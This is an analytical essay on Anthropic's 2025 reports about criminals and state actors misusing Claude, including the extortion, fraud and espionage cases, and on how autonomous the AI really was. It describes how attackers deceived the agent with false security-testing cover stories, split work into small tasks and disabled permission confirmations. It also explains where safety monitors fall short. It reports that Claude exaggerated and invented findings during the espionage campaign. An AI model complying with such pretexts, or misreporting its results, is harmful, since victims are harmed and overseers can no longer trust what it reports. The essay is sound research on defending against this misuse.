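# Anthropic's threat intelligence reports and the claim that AI misuse has become agentic

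## What the reports are and how Anthropic finds its cases

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and, increasingly, perform tasks on a computer. In 2025 it published three reports on people who had used Claude for crime, propaganda or espionage. In them, Anthropic argues that attackers who once asked an AI for advice now have it carry out part of the attack.

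The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), is labelled "March 2025" but came out on 23 April 2025. It describes four cases, the main one being a paid service that ran fake political accounts on social media. The second, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), came out in August. Its lead case is a criminal who used Claude to break into organisations and extort them, and it also covers cases of fraud and malware. The third, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), dates from 13 November and covers a single campaign, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The later two reports contain the boldest wording. In August Anthropic wrote that AI models were performing sophisticated cyberattacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out", and in both August and November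 it described a "fundamental shift".

### Agents, advisers and operators

In the web summary of its November report, Anthropic described agents as models that run in loops, taking actions, chaining tasks together and making decisions with only occasional human input. Whereas a chatbot answers and then waits, an agent gets a goal, picks a step, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and picks the next step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a computer. Agents often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data.

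An AI can act as an adviser or an operator in an attack. It is an adviser when it answers questions or writes text and code that a person then uses. It is an operator when it runs commands on a victim's systems itself or decides what the operation does next. One model can do both in the same attack, and Anthropic described Claude in the extortion case as "both a technical consultant and active operator". The role does not determine how much harm results, since an adviser that writes working ransomware may do more damage than an operator that botches an intrusion.

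Security researchers use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out or attempts malicious activity. Anthropic gives some of the actors it catches a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. The group behind the November campaign is GTG-1002.

### How a case is made

The cases come from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, part of Safeguards, the department that writes and enforces the company's usage rules. The team is led by Jacob Klein, who earlier built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*, the team also attacks Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways around them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

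Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says detection starts with classifiers, which are Claude models that the company has prompted or specially trained to detect one kind of violation each during a conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Repeated violations can lead Anthropic to warn the user or close the account.

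A classifier that scores one exchange at a time will miss harm that shows only across many exchanges. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the page or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the single request doesn't show which. Such a classifier can also flag innocent users, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. When Anthropic's researchers checked their classifiers in 2024, they found that the classifiers had flagged several groups of ordinary programming questions related to security or networking.

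Hierarchical summarisation is one answer to this. A model first summarises each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), in a few hundred tokens. In a second pass, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes what the user seems to be doing, rates the possible harm and cites typical exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report, opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and decides whether to act. Sumers and colleagues had staff compare the first-stage summaries with the originals, and the staff judged 96% accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. Anthropic built the method to monitor its "computer use" feature, which let Claude operate a desktop from October 2024. By February 2025, the worst behaviour it had found there, excluding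 that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the other tool, which analyses conversations across many users instead of focusing on one. It extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, groups similar conversations into clusters, and has a model write a title and summary for each cluster. Clio normally discards clusters with too few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety work, Anthropic lifts that restriction, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster back to the accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern exposed a spam network, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone.

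Beyond these tools the work is closer to detective work. Investigators look for odd spikes in an account's activity, compare outside threat data with their own records, and read the forums and messaging channels where criminals talk. Other companies and independent researchers send tips. The August report gives an unusually clear view of how mixed the routes are:

- Investigators found both the extortionist and a Chinese actor, whose campaign against Vietnamese targets ran for nine months, through what Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting.
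- Clio surfaced a Russian-speaking malware developer.
- Public reporting, widened by private exchanges with other companies, led to a large group of North Korean accounts.
- An independent researcher's lead exposed a bot that served romance scammers.
- Automated checks banned two accounts from another North Korean group before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned its other two.

Anthropic found two of the most serious cases of that summer because someone went looking, and it built dedicated detection for such activity only afterwards. This fits the company's description of the team as a "safety net" for harms its standard detection has missed. The published cases therefore depend partly on where a small group of people chose to look.

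Once investigators have a lead, they reconstruct what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts and share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can use to recognise an attack. In its summary of the August report, Anthropic (2025) lists authorities and third-party safety teams among the recipients. Anthropic then uses the findings to develop new classifiers.

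The last step is publication, and Anthropic publishes only some cases. The March report mentions "other activities" that it leaves out. In that report, Anthropic said it had picked examples that clearly showed emerging trends, and called them representative of wider patterns. It is more careful in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, where it writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

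### What Anthropic can and cannot see

Anthropic sees what people type into Claude and what Claude produces, but usually not what happens next. Tamkin and colleagues list the limits this places on Clio, and most of them apply to all of Anthropic's threat intelligence work. Conversations do not reveal their effects in the world or establish what a user intended, particularly if the user lies or spreads the work over several companies' models. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and an empty result does not prove that no misuse occurred.

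Anthropic can see more of an operation when the AI carries it out. An agent needs the results of each command to choose the next one, so those results pass through the model and leave a record. If Claude only writes a piece of malware, the record ends when the user copies the file. Agentic cases therefore make more detailed case studies, regardless of how common they are.

"We only have visibility into Claude usage," Anthropic wrote in November, but it added that the case probably reflected behaviour across all leading models. That extrapolation may well be right, but Anthropic cannot test it with its own data.

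Some use of Claude is also hidden from Anthropic, because certain business customers have had agreements under which it keeps none of their data. Few criminals will have such an agreement, though some steal credentials from companies that do business with Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Three months later Anthropic relaxed the rule for large customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which automated systems still scan a rolling window of traffic, but the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no review by Anthropic employees is required.

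### The March 2025 report

The first report shows these limits. In three of its four cases, Anthropic could not confirm that the work succeeded or even reached a victim.

In one case, a skilled actor was collecting leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras and wanted to try them against devices online. The actor already had a toolkit, subscriptions to commercial databases of breached data, and access to private communities that trade stealer logs, the bundles of passwords that malware takes from infected computers. Claude rewrote the toolkit to make it easier to maintain, wrote scripts to gather target addresses, helped process posts from the stealer-log channels, and improved the search interface. Anthropic conceded that a legitimate developer might also request some of this work, and that only the context made it malicious. It banned the account but did not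 learn whether anyone had gotten into a camera.

The recruitment fraud took less technical skill. Scammers posed as hiring managers at real companies and tried to get personal information from job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to make it sound like a native speaker had written it. They also had Claude draft interview questions and more convincing stories about the job. Anthropic did not confirm that any of the scams succeeded.

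In the third case, a user with little formal coding skill started with simple scripts and, with Claude's help, built two much larger tools. One was a kit for doxing (exposing people's private details) that came to include facial recognition and dark-web scanning. The other grew from a basic script generator into a graphical program for producing malware meant to evade security software and maintain access to an infected machine. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI can "flatten the learning curve" for criminals. The case does show a novice getting further than before, but it is weaker evidence that the novice became dangerous, because the company reported no test of the malware against real defences and never confirmed that anyone deployed it.

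Claude was an adviser in all three. A person asked, Claude wrote, and the person decided what to do with the result.

The owner of the influence service sold political messaging to clients in several countries and ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, each with its own invented personality and political leaning. The Hacker News (2025), drawing on Anthropic's longer account, reported at least four campaigns. They promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business while criticising European regulation, pushed themes of energy security to Europeans and cultural identity to Iranians, backed Albanian figures, and supported development projects and politicians in Kenya. Anthropic thought the themes were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm who was paying.

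Claude wrote the comments in the right language and in each persona's voice. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. The new element was that Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, according to the client's political aims. Structured records of each persona's attributes, past engagement and themes kept the accounts consistent over time. The accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

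By the definition above, Claude was an operator here, though a limited one. It repeatedly chose the next move, but each move was small, and people had already set the goals, personas and narratives. Anthropic's term "semi-autonomously" seems fair.

This is also the only one of the four cases with a confirmed effect outside the conversation. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. No post went viral, apparently by design, since the service aimed for long, steady contact and moderate-sounding views. The figure measures how many people the accounts reached, and nobody has shown that the accounts changed anyone's views. The Hacker News and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*, a catalogue entry on the four cases, both rely on Anthropic's account, so they add little evidence on this point.

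Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) discussed the March report alongside a milder finding that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published the year before. OpenAI had described covert operations' use of its tools as "evolution, not revolution", with actors mostly improving their content and working faster. Three of Anthropic's four cases fit that description well. Anthropic based its forecast on the fourth, writing that users were starting to have models orchestrate systems of many social media bots and that "as agentic AI systems improve we expect this trend to continue".

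## What the AI did in the August 2025 cases

Four months after the March report, Anthropic opened its next list of findings with the words "Agentic AI systems are being weaponized". The August report describes ten cases under that headline, and Claude's role varied considerably among them. In an extortion campaign, Claude worked inside victims' networks. For a group of North Korean remote workers and a UK-based ransomware seller, it supplied skills that Anthropic believes they lacked. In a long campaign against Vietnamese targets, it assisted an attacker who was already skilled.

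The headline claim is about autonomy, which is separate from skill. A beginner can have a chatbot write a program far beyond the beginner's own ability without the AI doing anything by itself, and an expert can give an agent work that the expert could have done alone. A case in which Claude supplied skill the user lacked therefore supports the headline only if Claude also acted as an operator.

### The extortion case

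The extortionist, GTG-2002, stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic calls the method "vibe hacking", a term it took from security researchers. In vibe hacking, the attacker gives a coding agent general goals and lets it carry out the intrusion. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

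The human actor set up the operation by running Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and writing a file of standing instructions for the agent. The file contained a cover story that the actor was testing networks under official support contracts, along with preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic published only a simulated version, which includes a seven-step checklist for each new network and a request for answers in Russian. According to Anthropic's simulated summary of a session, the actor had also disabled confirmations, the points at which a coding agent stops to ask permission. Without them, an agent can run a long series of commands before a person looks at any of them.

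To find targets, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an organisation's network from outside. It identified vulnerable ones, and its scripts sorted the results by country and technology. The actor apparently had no fixed list of victims. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, which suggests that the scans strongly influenced who was attacked.

Once inside a network, Claude Code identified the most important servers and extracted several sets of login credentials. Anthropic describes Claude's role at this stage both as "direct operational support during live intrusions" and as "guidance" on gaining higher privileges and on lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The agent evidently ran some commands and the human may have typed others, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. In November Anthropic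 added that humans had "remained very much in the loop".

Claude also wrote tools for the attack. It disguised an existing program so that Microsoft's antivirus software would not recognise it, and wrote a replacement for part of it from scratch. When the first disguises failed, it came up with others. This work resembles Claude's role as an adviser on the malware kit in the March report, but here the tools were used directly in intrusions that Claude was also helping to run.

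Claude Code then extracted and sorted records from victims that included a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. The records contained social security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled documents. According to Anthropic, Claude decided which data to take. Of all the decisions in the case, this one most clearly belongs to an operator, although the company writes in its web summary that Claude "was allowed" to make such choices, meaning that the actor had delegated them.

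Ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's files, but this actor threatened to expose stolen data instead. Claude analysed the stolen financial data to set a ransom for each victim and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures. The notes appeared on victims' machines at start-up and gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared extorting the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and blackmailing the individuals named in it. The human probably made the final choice, since the plans laid out options and recommended one.

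The figures are imprecise. Anthropic's report describes ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but elsewhere says that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The full report describes the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected, while the web summary says they were "targeted". Neither version says how many lost data, how many received a demand, or whether anyone paid. The Japan Times (2025) repeated the range of demands and did not mention payments either.

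Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. Sriram's Reuters article, *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, noted that Anthropic had not published technical indicators such as IP addresses or prompts. This is true of the extortion case, though the report does print the ransomware seller's contact details. Anthropic shared the indicators privately with its partners, but anyone else has little to help them match the extortion campaign to a known breach.

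Claude still counts as an operator here, because it ran commands on victims' systems and made some of the choices. The BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* described Claude as writing code that could hack into organisations, which would make it an adviser. Anthropic's Jacob Klein, however, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. The stage-by-stage account doesn't quite support Klein's description, and nobody outside the company can work out how Claude and the human divided the work without real transcripts or a count of the human's prompts.

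Klein also said that a single "sophisticated actor" could now do what had once taken a team of them. The actor in this case had written down a preferred method for each stage of an intrusion, which takes a good deal of knowledge about intrusions. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can help a capable criminal do much more, but weak evidence that it can make an incapable person capable.

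### The North Korean remote workers

For years North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, so that their wages reach the regime in spite of sanctions. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that put the income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The company found a large number of accounts connected to the scheme and broke down what their users did with Claude:

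| Category | Share of activity | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end development | 61% | Building the parts of websites and apps that users see |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, practice answers |
| Back-end development | 3% | Servers and the interfaces behind an app |

Roughly 80% of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic does not explain how this fits with the table, in which the three programming categories add up to 90%. Some of the programming may have been for job applications, since the workers also used Claude during coding tests.

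Claude acted as an adviser throughout. It invented career histories, tailored résumés, suggested interview answers, explained and corrected code, and drafted emails to colleagues. A person then passed the work off as their own. The scheme is harmful, but Anthropic's account does not describe Claude breaking into a system or deciding the next step in the fraud.

Anthropic calls the workers' "complete dependency" on AI its most striking finding and writes that they do not appear able to code, debug or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy, and Anthropic says in its web summary that AI "has eliminated this constraint". To illustrate this dependency, it gives simulated prompts in which users ask how to check whether a programming language is installed, how to use Outlook, and what a smiley means.

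Chat logs can't prove that someone lacks a skill, because they leave out whatever the person did without asking, and people also ask an AI to do things they could do themselves because it is quicker. The August report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer, found through Clio, who "relied heavily on Claude for implementation", yet Anthropic credited this person with strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows. Heavy use is therefore not enough to show incompetence. How basic the questions are is a better guide, and some of the simulated ones are very basic, but even a competent web developer might ask basic questions about Outlook if they had never used it.

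It is also hard to know who is using an account. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) quotes Trevor Hilligoss of the security company SpyCloud, who said that people with very good English sit the interviews, then hand the job to a developer. Those developers often juggle several jobs and personas. A worker who baffles colleagues a month later may therefore not be the person who was interviewed, and an account full of naive questions may not belong to whoever passed the technical test.

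Employers often rate the workers highly. Axios reported that they are "often exceptional at their jobs", and Sandra Joyce of Google recalled one employer who, when warned about a suspected North Korean, replied "that is my best guy". This appears to conflict with Anthropic's account but does not refute it, because employers judge the finished work, and an AI may have produced much of it.

A better check is *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, in which the security research teams Flare and IBM X-Force examined workers' browsing histories, translation records and internal documents. These show a daily routine of opening a task, translating it, asking ChatGPT for a solution, translating the answer, searching Google, and submitting code. Managers often noticed problems. Some had to walk a worker through basic steps, and others warned workers about their performance or fired them.

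So the workers do rely heavily on AI, and not only on Claude. But Flare and IBM X-Force also describe people whom the state picks out in middle school for mathematical talent and trains at elite institutions. Most have at least moderate English. They often wrote messages in English and then translated them into Korean to check the meaning, which suggests they could write the language. Flare and IBM X-Force also found that workers sometimes hired outside help for freelance jobs they couldn't do. Workers therefore had ways to make up for missing skills before chatbots existed, and AI may mainly be a cheaper one.

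One company's logs can also understate how much an attacker used AI. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), an investigation for the security company Expel, found that a North Korean malware group had built two new tools entirely with AI. Prompts the group accidentally leaked confirmed this. When Expel reported the group's ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI described "limited ChatGPT usage" and no sustained malware development. But the group also used Cursor, another AI coding product, so each provider saw only part of the work, and the part OpenAI saw looked fairly harmless.

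This evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the workers rely on AI, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't do the work without it. To show that AI had removed the training bottleneck, Anthropic would need evidence that North Korea now deploys people it never trained, and it offers none. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, made a more modest claim. He told the BBC that cultural and technical isolation makes the deception harder for these workers and that AI can help them overcome it, but that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves".

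### The ransomware seller

GTG-5004 had been advertising ransomware-as-a-service on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Under this model, a developer supplies the malicious software and customers carry out the attacks. Anthropic lists the basic ransomware at $400, a full kit with a control console at $800, and a separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software at $1,200. The seller described the products as "for educational and research use only" while promoting them to criminals.

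According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able to implement encryption, anti-analysis techniques or the manipulation of Windows internals without Claude, and could not fix complex components when they failed. The product still improved in phases, from basic encryption to more advanced delivery methods, as the seller kept telling Claude what to do next. The inability to troubleshoot is the stronger evidence that the seller lacked expertise, because an expert who let an AI write the first draft to save time could usually tell what was wrong with it.

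However, readers have to take this on trust. For the remote workers, Anthropic at least provided simulated versions of the revealing questions. For GTG-5004, it published screenshots of sales posts, which show that somebody was selling ransomware but not who understood it. The report also doesn't identify any buyers or victims. Anthropic's analysts judged the malware capable, which is some evidence, but the claim that a person with little skill put capable ransomware on sale is better supported than any claim about damage.

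Claude was again an adviser. It wrote the ransomware, the seller marketed it, and any attack would have been up to the customers. Like ransomware written by hand, the program runs automatically on a victim's machine, and no AI model chooses its steps.

### The Vietnam campaign

The attacker in the Vietnam case did not need such help to get started. Anthropic describes a sophisticated Chinese actor with expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, who used Claude throughout the nine-month campaign. According to the full report, the actor appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. The web summary describes only an "attempt" to compromise the telecommunications providers.

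The actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods in which each tactic is a goal, such as reconnaissance or lateral movement. The count measures only how many kinds of task Claude had some part in, so it does not show that Claude ran the attack almost from start to finish. Lateral movement would be counted whether the actor asked Claude one question about it or Claude spent the night moving through a network as an agent.

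Claude's role was narrower than one might infer from the number. It wrote scanning tools, improved the actor's password attacks, developed exploits, analysed the results of reconnaissance and helped plan lateral movement. The planning is closest to an operator's role because it concerns the next step in the attack, but Anthropic does not report that Claude decided on that step or carried it out. Anthropic calls Claude an assistant in this campaign and lists its jobs as "technical advisor, code developer, security analyst, and operational consultant".

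*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, confirms that the number of techniques an actor uses is a poor guide to the risk it poses. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and scored each actor's risk based on its threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with that score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques, while the group behind the November espionage campaign used 30 and received the maximum score. Guru and colleagues attribute that group's score to its use of an agent to link the stages of an attack. Anthropic devised the score, which measures concern rather than autonomy, but the result is still a reason not to read much into "12 of 14".

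Some of the smaller fraud cases also involved agentic products without being clear examples of agentic misuse. A Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to build and maintain a shop for stolen credit cards, including software that switched between three card-checking services. Claude Code is an agent, but here it was used for programming, and the software it helped build checked the cards. An actor on a Russian-speaking forum came closer to agentic misuse by connecting Claude through MCP to data that malware had stolen, so that it could sort victims' browsing habits into profiles. Anthropic describes analysis that would help someone choose targets, but no attack by Claude itself.

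Of the three cases Anthropic put first, only the extortion case clearly shows AI acting as the operator. The remote workers and the ransomware seller fit Anthropic's second finding, that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". That finding could be true without any agents, since a chatbot that writes good code and keeps answering questions would be enough to lower those barriers.

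## How autonomous the November 2025 espionage campaign was

In the August extortion case, a person directed Claude's work inside victims' networks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying operation that it called the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The operation, which Anthropic had detected in mid-September, used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

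Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that as many as four succeeded and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that the company did not explain in November how it had noticed the operation. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath that one of the company's automated detection systems had prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to the transcript in the House Committee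 on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

### The framework and its approval points

The attackers built a framework around the model that split up the work, kept records and moved from one stage to the next. It used MCP to connect Claude Code to mostly open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, the framework gave small jobs to separate instances of Claude and used the results to set further jobs. It could work on several targets at once and resume after an interruption. The attackers falsely told Claude that the work was defensive security testing.

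Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Chose targets and started the run |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weak points | Gave general direction |
| 3. Vulnerabilities | Wrote and tested exploit code | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out what they opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
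| 5. Data collection | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote records of the attack | Apparently handed access to other teams |

Claude was clearly an operator, but it is harder to tell how much it decided. Anthropic describes Claude as an "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks, but two sentences later calls it an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. The first description implies that Claude planned much of the operation, and the second that the attackers' ordinary code set the order of events while Claude filled in the steps. Both could be partly true, and Anthropic has not published the logs that would show how much Claude planned.

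The approval points, where the AI's work waited for a human decision, also restricted Claude less than the name suggests. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude finds a vulnerability and confirms that its exploit works before a person approves exploitation. In the other, Claude logs in to a database with stolen credentials, extracts password data, creates a backdoor account and downloads the results before a person reviews them and approves the "final exfiltration targets".

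Someone had presumably authorised the use of those credentials earlier, so Claude had some supervision. But people seem to have approved a general direction and then looked at the results, without approving each damaging act. This is better evidence of autonomy than the widely reported percentage.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic does not define what its best-known figure, 80–90%, measures, and its wording varies. According to the full report, Claude did "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work". The web summary applies the figure to "the campaign", which should include choosing targets and building tools. In his written testimony, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks and said people reviewed Claude's output and directed it in the rest. In his spoken statement, he described it as the share of work that had previously required humans.

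Claude's share of the tasks depends on where one task ends and the next begins, so counting one scan as ten tasks would raise that share without changing what anyone did. Anthropic says it based its figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. That sounds like an analysts' estimate, probably a reasonable one, rather than a count that others could repeat.

The two worked examples do allow a rough calculation of the share of time:

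| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Possible human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14.3% |

The human share is lowest when the shortest human time is paired with the longest AI time. For the vulnerability, that is 2 minutes out of 242, or 0.8%. The share is highest with the opposite pairing, 10 minutes out of 70, or about 14%. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the human share would be about 3–5% in both examples.

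Anthropic, however, estimates human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Either "effort" means something other than time, or people spent a good deal of time on tasks the examples leave out. Time is an odd measure of autonomy, because a slower model would have taken up a larger share of the hours without doing more of the work.

Counting human decisions gives a different picture of the campaign's autonomy. Anthropic's web summary mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here probably means the attack on a single target, since in the full report a campaign begins when an operator enters a target. Complete runs against 30 targets would then have needed 120 to 180 decisions, though the real total was presumably lower because most attempts failed. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote that people intervened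 only four to six times in the entire campaign. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, also treats the four to six decision points as the total for all 30 targets.

The word "critical" may also leave out smaller interventions. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The Wall Street Journal that people stepped in at a few "chokepoints" to tell Claude to continue or stop, or to ask whether it was sure about something that looked wrong. Asking Claude to check its work is closer to supervision than to routine approval. A few human decisions can also matter more than thousands of automated steps, since these organisations were attacked only because a person chose them.

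Klein also told CyberScoop that Claude did the work of about ten people. Graham gave Congress the same number as a preliminary estimate, describing a ten-person team under one human operator. One person in eleven is 9%, close to the lower end of Anthropic's estimate of human effort, although the company doesn't say that the two figures are connected. Comparing Claude's work to that of ten people measures uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Uplift can be large even when autonomy is low. An ordinary network scanner, for example, operates with almost no autonomy but saves people from checking thousands of machines by hand.

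None of these measures includes the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and the one that relied most on people. Its builders could reuse it, so the human share of the whole project would fall with each new target. This campaign spread the building work over only thirty targets and a handful of successes.

Anthropic's other argument for autonomy is speed. Its web summary originally described "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected on 14 November, the day after publication, to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Lee was still using the uncorrected figure when he wrote about the December hearing. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each command or copying answers out of a chatbot, so it rules out Claude having been only an adviser. But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so the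 speed shows that the operation was automated without showing that Claude was making the decisions.

### Invented findings and failed intrusions

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would exaggerate its access, and said "that's what required the human review". According to Anthropic's report, the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully. Such careful checking is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes, unless the checks were very quick or took place outside the examples.

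Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they were a limit of the models available in 2025. *BlueSTAR* recounts that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach that an autonomous system of agents, all models under evaluation, had carried out from start to finish.

The errors also bear on an objection from Dan Tentler, a security researcher who found it implausible that attackers could get such reliable work from models that gave everyone else "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Murray (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, quoted the phrase in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* and raised a similar doubt. Murray thought Claude's false reports of success might explain why the group broke into so few of its targets.

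But the attackers didn't need Claude to be reliable, because they could try many targets at once and drop those where the attack failed. An invented password does the attackers little harm, since the login fails and they can move on. Four successes out of 30 is about 13%, and nobody has published the rate a human team would have achieved against the same organisations. A low success rate doesn't show that a person was doing the work, though it may show that Claude was a poor operator. Murray also accepted that many steps in an intrusion are close enough to programming for Claude Code to carry them out.

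Other outside experts mostly differed over how to describe the campaign. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and saw "advanced automation" more than true autonomy, with people supervising the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought it mattered that the AI had largely orchestrated them.

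James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a middle position in The Star, saying that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". All four descriptions are compatible with Anthropic's table of phases. The experts had only the published account to judge from, so their doubts about the percentage are informed guesses rather than measurements.

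### The missing evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. Murray pointed out that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. A security specialist writing as djnn complained in The Stack that little in the report was verifiable. By contrast, The Stack noted, the security company Volexity had included indicators in its report a month earlier on another apparently China-linked group using AI.

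Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers that had sharing agreements with Anthropic. This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the information from all defenders, but companies outside those agreements still could not use the indicators to check their own systems. Anthropic has since changed its practice and included indicators in its September 2026 report (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

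Indicators would not have settled how autonomous the campaign was, however. They could confirm that an attack took place and help link its victims, but an address or a file fingerprint looks the same whether a person or a model chose to use it. To judge Claude's autonomy, outsiders would need transcripts, the number of messages people typed, and some account of which steps the framework's own code controlled. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also complained that the report lacked detail, which is a more serious problem for judging autonomy than the lack of indicators.

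### Attribution and motive

Klein's team based its attribution partly on the network the attackers used to hide their location. According to Graham, technical evidence from that network pointed to China, and the targets matched those Chinese state hackers were known to pursue. The operators also worked Chinese business hours, with breaks for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off.

The attackers' working hours suggest they were in China, but several countries share China's time zone, and a careful group could imitate a schedule. The holidays they observed narrow the possibilities somewhat. Neither shows that a government was paying them. The network evidence could be much stronger, especially if it overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, but Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders can't assess the company's judgement of "high confidence".

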